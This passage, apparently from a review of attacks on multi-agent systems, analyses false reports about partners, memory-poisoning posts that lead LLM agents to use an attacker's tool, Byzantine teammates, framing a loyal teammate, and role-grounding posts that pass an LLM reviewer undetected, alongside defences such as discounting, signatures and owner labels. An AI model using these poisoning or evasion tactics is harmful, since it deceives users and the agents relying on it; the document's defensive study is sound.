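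### How far the attack might carry beyond the simulation

Bu and colleagues built the platform where their agents read posts, designed the attack, chose the comparison attacks and ran the tests. Agents on a real platform might see the attacker's post among thousands of others, or never store anything from it. There is some evidence that posts can get into a working agent's memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes personal agents that browse social posts in the background in the same session they use to serve their user, so misinformation from the posts can affect what they later do for the user.

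The user's own preferences may offer some protection, but Bu and colleagues do not report a test in which the user had already asked for a different tool. In the password experiments, adding the user's own login next to the stranger's reduced misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 1 with one model and from 31 to 0 with another. If preferences work the same way, the attack would do the most harm where the user has never expressed a preference, which is nearly always the case for a new kind of tool.

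So and colleagues also found that agents retrieved the wrong person's information much more often than they acted on it. In a shared memory with 763 logins from 99 users, the notes retrieved for a task included somebody else's login for 85 percent of the apps it required. With notes in their ordinary form, agents used somebody else's login in at most 3 of 60 runs. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of mixing between users as an accident of shared memory. An attacker can cause it deliberately, and more effectively, by choosing a subject on which the victim's memory is empty and supplying the only note.

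## Which defences have been proposed, and what do they cost?

A false report does the most harm when the victim has nothing to compare it with. As a defence, a designer can make the agent trust reports less, train it alongside adversaries, have it ask for evidence that is hard to fake, or build it to need less information about others. Most tests of these defences involve compromised teammates or misread posts, and very few involve a false signal about somebody's disposition.

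### Discounting what others report

The stag hunter with a starting belief of 0.9 lost 0.7 points a game to a worthless "hostile" label because it took the label to be 90 percent accurate. Suppose it now allows a probability *c* that an adversary controls the channel and reports "hostile" whatever the truth. A cooperative subject then gets the label with probability 0.1 + 0.9c, and a hostile subject gets it with probability 0.9 + 0.1c. By Bayes' rule:

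P(cooperative | "hostile") = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9c) / (0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9c) + 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1c))

= (0.09 + 0.81c) / (0.18 + 0.82c)

The hunter keeps cooperating if this is at least 2/3, which simplifies to 0.79c ≥ 0.09. It therefore ignores the label when it estimates the chance that the channel is captured at about 11.4 percent or more. The table shows the hunter's average payoff.

| | Honest channel | Captured channel |
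|---|---|---|
| Hunter heeds the label | 3.69 | 2.90 |
| Hunter ignores the label | 3.60 | 3.60 |

A hunter that ignores the label scores 0.09 points less per game if the channel is honest and 0.7 points more if it isn't. A hunter that is unsure about *c* should therefore lean towards distrusting the label, at least in this population.

The hunter can also use the messages to update *c*, the probability that the channel is captured. An honest channel would carry a "hostile" label for 18 percent of subjects and a captured one for all of them, so each "hostile" label about a new subject multiplies the odds of capture by 5.6. A hunter that starts with *c* at 1 percent reaches 5 percent after one label and 24 percent after two. The adversary spoils two games, and the hunter ignores the adversary's messages from the third game on.

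A more patient adversary would call only 18 percent of subjects hostile, choose them all from the cooperative ones, and call everyone else cooperative. The hunter then can't detect the attack from how often the adversary calls subjects hostile. A hunter that acts on these reports earns 3.42 on average, 0.18 less than it would earn by ignoring them. The adversary does less damage per game, but it can continue until the hunter compares the labels with what the subjects did.

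The hunter should be just as cautious about praise. If half of all subjects are cooperative, it should ignore a "cooperative" label when it thinks there is more than a 41 percent chance that the channel labels everyone cooperative.

### Training among compromised teammates

Discounting reports requires an estimate of how often sources lie, which designers rarely have. Without one, they can train agents alongside adversaries. Training with false social value orientation (SVO) angles protected only the agent the lie was about. In research on compromised teammates, the agents being trained are the ones that must decide whom to trust.

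Engineers call a failure *Byzantine* when a component keeps running but may do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a hidden type, either cooperative or adversarial. At most one agent is adversarial, and an adversary chooses that agent's actions. Types stay the same throughout an episode. Each agent forms a belief about its teammates' types from what it has seen so far and acts on that belief.

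Earlier methods looked for one policy that does best on average over all the types the teammates might have. Such a policy has to compromise between working with a loyal team and guarding against a traitor, whereas an agent that keeps a belief about its teammates' types can do whichever the evidence supports. Li and colleagues prove that, given enough time, acting on this belief does at least as well as the single policy against the worst adversary, because updating by Bayes' rule eventually identifies the true types. The proof does not cover brief encounters.

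Applying Bayes' rule exactly would require knowing the other agents' policies, so a neural network estimates the types from each agent's history instead. Half of the training episodes had no adversary. In the other half, an adversary controlled one randomly chosen agent. The adversary trained for more rounds than the defenders so that they faced an opponent that had adapted to them.

In the simplest of the three test games, two agents play 100 rounds in which they must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. An agent has to learn to be predictable with a loyal partner and to choose at random with an adversary, which can exploit any pattern. The most the agent can expect against an adversary is a reward of 50.

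The researchers froze the trained defenders and trained a new adversary against each position in the team. The defenders came close to the best achievable reward in all three games and did about as well as a version that received the true types. The researchers also tested the defenders with teammates that moved at random, noise in the agents' observations, and adversaries trained against other teams. On average across all the threats, the method outperformed the competing methods by 5.81 percent in the matching game, 5.88 percent in a food-gathering game and 25.45 percent in a StarCraft II battle.

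With no attacker present, the method performed on par with MAPPO, a standard training method without this defence. The evidence is a set of learning curves, and the researchers saved versions of the agents that had become more robust without losing cooperative reward, which makes the apparent lack of a performance loss less surprising. The StarCraft team also had four units against three, so it could lose one to the adversary and still fight on equal terms. The researchers also had to do extensive tuning, because training could be unstable when the adversary learned faster than the defenders.

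The adversary in these tests replaces actions and sends no reports about anyone. One battle came close to involving a false friendly signal. A compromised unit advanced, and two teammates trained with an earlier method retreated, apparently mistaking it for an ally coming to help. Their retreat exposed a weaker unit, which the enemy destroyed.

Having an agent estimate who is compromised also gives an adversary a new way to mislead it. Suppose a loyal agent has three teammates, A, B and C, and A is the traitor. Under the training odds, the agent initially assigns a 14 percent probability to A being compromised. A then provokes B into a move that would be ten times as likely if B were the traitor. The agent's probability that B is the traitor rises to 62.5 percent, and its probability for A falls to about 6 percent, because it assumes that there is at most one traitor. None of the tested threats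 involved framing a loyal teammate in this way.

### Why a clean record is not proof

Sun and Wang (2026) prove in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* that a long record of good results can't show whom to trust if the attacker holds back.

In the model, a central controller plans an action for every team member. A hidden group of members sees the plan and may replace its own part of it. The controller sees the reward and the resulting state, but not what each member did. It aims to find the policy that gives the best result when the replacements are as harmful as possible.

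For example, suppose a team can take a safe route worth 0.5 or a fast route worth 1, and a hidden traitor could reduce the fast route's value to 0. If the traitor never acts, the fast route has a perfect record. A team that always takes it gives up a guaranteed 0.5 each time, but its record is identical to that of a team whose traitor has no power over the fast route.

Sun and Wang divide a team's shortfall from the best guarantee into two parts. The first is the shortfall under the attack that took place, and the second is the difference between that attack and the worst possible one, which cannot be determined from the record. Their learning method shrinks the first part without identifying the traitors, and its bound on the average shortfall falls roughly tenfold when the number of episodes rises a hundredfold. No method can guarantee to remove the second part using only what the controller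 sees.

They also show that randomizing gains the team nothing in the worst case if the attacker sees the plan first, but can be essential if the attacker has to commit before seeing it, as in the matching game.

The theorem concerns replaced actions, but a source of reports poses a similar problem. The source can report accurately for a year to earn the victim's trust, then lie about the one partner who matters. Auditing its earlier reports would not expose the plan.

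### Telling an adversary from an unskilled partner

Behaviour is harder to fake than words, because the subject has to carry it out and bear the consequences. But the victim still has to interpret it, which is especially difficult in *ad hoc teamwork*, where agents must cooperate with partners they have never met. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out that an agent may need to respond differently to an adversary than to an unskilled partner. The unskilled partner may need an easier task or more information, both of which would help an adversary.

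Suppose 70 percent of partners are skilled and fail at a task 5 percent of the time, 25 percent are unskilled and fail 30 percent of the time, and 5 percent are adversaries that fail on purpose 60 percent of the time. The table shows what an agent should believe after seeing a new partner fail.

| Failures in a row | Skilled | Unskilled | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 25% | 54% | 21% |
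| 2 | 4% | 53% | 43% |
| 3 | under 1% | 38% | 61% |

The adversary becomes the most likely explanation only after three failures. If the adversary failed only 30 percent of the time, the agent could never distinguish it from an unskilled partner by counting failures, and would never assign more than a 17 percent probability to its partner being an adversary. The timing of the failures might still help, because an adversary would fail when failure does the most harm.

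An adversary can also exploit this uncertainty by accurately reporting an unskilled partner's failures but describing them as sabotage. The agent receiving the report could check every failure and still wrongly conclude that the partner is hostile.

Fujimoto and colleagues offer research directions but no experiments. They argue that researchers must specify how often adversaries join a group, how varied they are, and how rewards should account for them. The percentages in the table are assumptions of this kind, and changing them changes the answer. The 2023 Bayesian method avoids these choices by recognizing only two types. It was tested with a randomly moving teammate, but it has no separate category for a well-meaning partner that plays badly.

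### Signals that cost something to send

A subject can counter a false accusation by sending a signal that would leave a hostile agent worse off, even if the victim believed it. In the stag hunt, the victim's trust raises a hostile subject's payoff from 2 to 3. It raises the payoff of a cooperative subject that always hunts the stag from 0 to 4. If sending the signal reduces the subject's payoff by between 1 and 4 points, only a cooperative subject has a reason to send it, so the victim can believe it whatever the adversary has reported.

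The range is narrower for a subject that would hunt hares if it expected distrust, because it would get 2 without the signal and so would give up at most 2 to be trusted. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's costly reassurance also works only within a limited range of costs, and that too is a result about a model.

Suppose a subject loses just over 1 point by sending the signal, and 90 percent of subjects are cooperative. If the victim demands the signal from everyone and defects against anyone who doesn't send it, each pair earns about 6.7 points on average. That is much better than the 3.1 points a pair earns when the victim believes an adversary that calls everybody hostile, but worse than the 7.5 it would earn with no attack and no signal. The victim could reduce the loss by demanding the signal only after a warning, but an adversary could then make honest subjects lose points by accusing them.

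The loss a subject accepts to send the signal also has to grow with the stakes. If every payoff were ten times as large, a hostile subject would gain 10 from being trusted and would accept losing 1 to send the signal. And the subject has to know that it needs to send one. The van driver in the ramp example never hears the accusation, so he has no reason to answer it.

A refundable deposit would be cheaper for honest subjects, because they lose it only if they defect. But a judge has to decide whether they defected, and an adversary that can mislead the judge could make an honest subject lose its deposit as well as its reputation.

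### Knowing who spoke, and whose preference it is

A *digital signature* is a code that a sender computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. A valid signature therefore shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Signatures stop an adversary from impersonating the subject or changing an honest witness's report, unless the adversary has stolen the signing key. Suppose the stag hunter estimates a 12 percent chance that the channel is captured, with 8 of those points coming from possible impersonation. That is above its threshold, so it ignores all warnings. If signatures rule out impersonation, the chance drops to 4 percent and the hunter can use the warnings again, which raises its expected payoff from 3.60 to about 3.66.

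A signature identifies the witness, but the victim still has to judge what the witness saw and whether it is honest, because a competitor can sign a slander with its own name. If the lie comes to light, the victim can hold the competitor responsible. This may deter some liars, but not one that can easily replace its identity.

Correct sender names did not stop the role-grounding attack that Bu and colleagues tested, and neither did screening posts for malicious content. When they had GPT-5.6-Luna review posts from five subject areas, it flagged the posts that posed as a trusted source in all five, but passed the role-grounding posts every time with a stated confidence of at least 98 percent. Those posts contained no forged identity or invented claim for the reviewer to find.

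When the attacker's post contained no quoted conversation, 95 percent of Mem0's notes named the right person, compared with 18 percent under the full attack. But a platform couldn't solve the problem by blocking quoted conversations. When the researchers replaced them with a task brief, a delivery report or a repost of the owner's notes, agents still chose the attacker's tool in 51 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the format and the memory system.

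Storing every preference with its owner's name is more direct, and the reminder to do so sharply reduced the attacker's success. But Bu and colleagues do not report how many genuine preferences the memory systems then marked as having an unknown owner. An agent that sets too many of these aside would have to keep asking its user the same questions. Owner labels also don't help when they are false, for instance when an adversary has attributed an invented preference to the user.

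### Judging others by one's own standards

An agent that doesn't ask what others want can't believe a lie about it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, build agents that care about others without seeing their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. It then applies the same prediction to another agent's experience:

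estimated reward of *j* = f_i(what *j* observed, what *j* did, what *j* observed next)

Here f_i is agent *i*'s model of its own reward. In effect, *i* estimates what it would have earned in *j*'s place. The researchers feed this estimate into standard social preferences, such as SVO or a dislike of unequal outcomes. They then either add the result to the agent's reward or use it to weight the agent's learning updates.

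In the main experiments, all agents have the same reward function, so an agent's good model of its own reward also fits the others'. In a five-agent version of Escape Room, the lever game from the PIMbot tests, three agents must pull the lever so the other two can leave. Selfish learners earned nothing, while the best self-referenced agents reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.

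In Clean Up, apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. The most productive group of five agents with access to true rewards harvested 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none. Self-referenced agents that disliked inequality harvested about 12 percent fewer and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if the agents leave some uneaten, self-referenced agents could earn twice the total return of selfish learners, but agents with access to true rewards earned even more.

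This approach prevents some attacks. In Figura and colleagues' study, an adversary replaced a team's goal by sending false reward estimates, but self-referenced agents don't exchange such estimates. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations, so it can't receive reports about what someone wants or how cooperative they are.

Other attacks are still possible. During training, each agent receives records of what the others observed and did, and an adversary could alter these records to make a hungry cleaner look well fed. The main experiments have no adversary, so they don't measure how much damage that would do.

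The approach also introduces a misattribution when *j*'s tastes differ from *i*'s, because the estimate describes what *i* would want in *j*'s place. In the earlier gift example, an agent that would value the gift at 3 would give it to everyone, including people whom the gift harms by 1. If a share *s* of recipients have the agent's tastes, each gift changes the pair's total by an average of 4*s* − 2. For an agent that believes every claim about the gift, the average is 4*h* − 2, where *h* is the share of claims that are true. Judging by its own tastes therefore gives an agent better results per gift only if recipients share those tastes more often than the claims it hears are true.

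Mohamed and colleagues tested differing tastes by making apples worth 2 to two of the five Clean Up agents and 1 to the rest. Self-referenced agents still divided the return more evenly than agents with true rewards, and the total was similar. But no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when its members could see everyone's rewards. The test therefore couldn't show the harm of misjudging those values, and the researchers leave open whether self-reference would mislead agents that did act on them. Apples were also good for everyone in this game, so the test didn't cover the worse mistake of giving others something that harms them, such as apples to a neighbour who is allergic.

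A further experiment shows that agents can misjudge each other even when their tastes don't differ. When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map, cooperation collapsed among the inequality-averse agents that added the estimate to their reward. Their reward estimates were as accurate as before, but a term that predicts how well another agent is about to do made them react to inequalities that did not exist. Adding the same term to agents with true rewards destroyed their cooperation too.

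The similar-preferences assumption that Ward and colleagues proposed for assistants has the same weakness, because it protects people with ordinary tastes better than people with unusual ones. An adversary that can choose whom the agent meets could exploit this by sending it people with unusual tastes. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own standards and correct them using what others do. This should reduce honest mistakes, but it would again let an adversary influence the estimate by provoking misleading behaviour.

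### Resisting false warnings and heeding true ones

A group that resists bad advice may also underuse good advice. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes teams of language models that ranked items in two survival exercises, one set on the Moon and the other at sea. When one member received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to sabotage the team, the team's performance fell very little. The researchers hypothesize that discussion dilutes any view far from the group's, which would also explain why the teams failed to make good use of their experts. The saboteur gave bad advice about objects and made no claims about its teammates, so the experiment did not test misattributed preferences.

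The stag hunt illustrates when distrust is worthwhile. A hunter gains *g* by heeding an honest channel and loses *l* by heeding one that an adversary uses to call everybody hostile. The hunter does better to ignore the channel when the chance that an adversary controls it exceeds g / (g + l).

| Share of cooperative subjects | Gain from an honest channel | Loss from a captured channel | Chance of capture above which to ignore it |
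|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.70 | 11% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 41% |
| 70% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 82% |

When most subjects are cooperative, a warning can prevent little harm and may spoil a good partnership. When more of them are hostile, the hunter gains little by cooperating with a subject it knows nothing about, so it should listen to warnings even from a channel that is probably captured. A level of suspicion that suits one population can therefore be badly wrong for another.

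These figures count only the hunter's payoff. If we add the subject's, the pair scores higher in all three rows when the hunter ignores the channel, even an honest one. With 90 percent cooperative subjects, the pair averages 7.5 points if the hunter ignores the labels and 7.14 if it follows them. A false alarm about a cooperative subject lowers the pair's total by 5 points, while trusting a hostile subject lowers it by only 1. A designer who cares about both parties should therefore make the agent slower to believe accusations than self-interest would suggest, unless a hostile partner can do much more harm than in this game.

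An adversary could also exploit distrust by sending warnings so absurd that the hunter stops listening. This would help hostile subjects, because the hunter would also ignore accurate warnings about them. When 70 percent of subjects are cooperative, the hunter's average payoff falls from 3.27 to 2.80 if it gives up on an otherwise honest channel, even though it has believed no lies.
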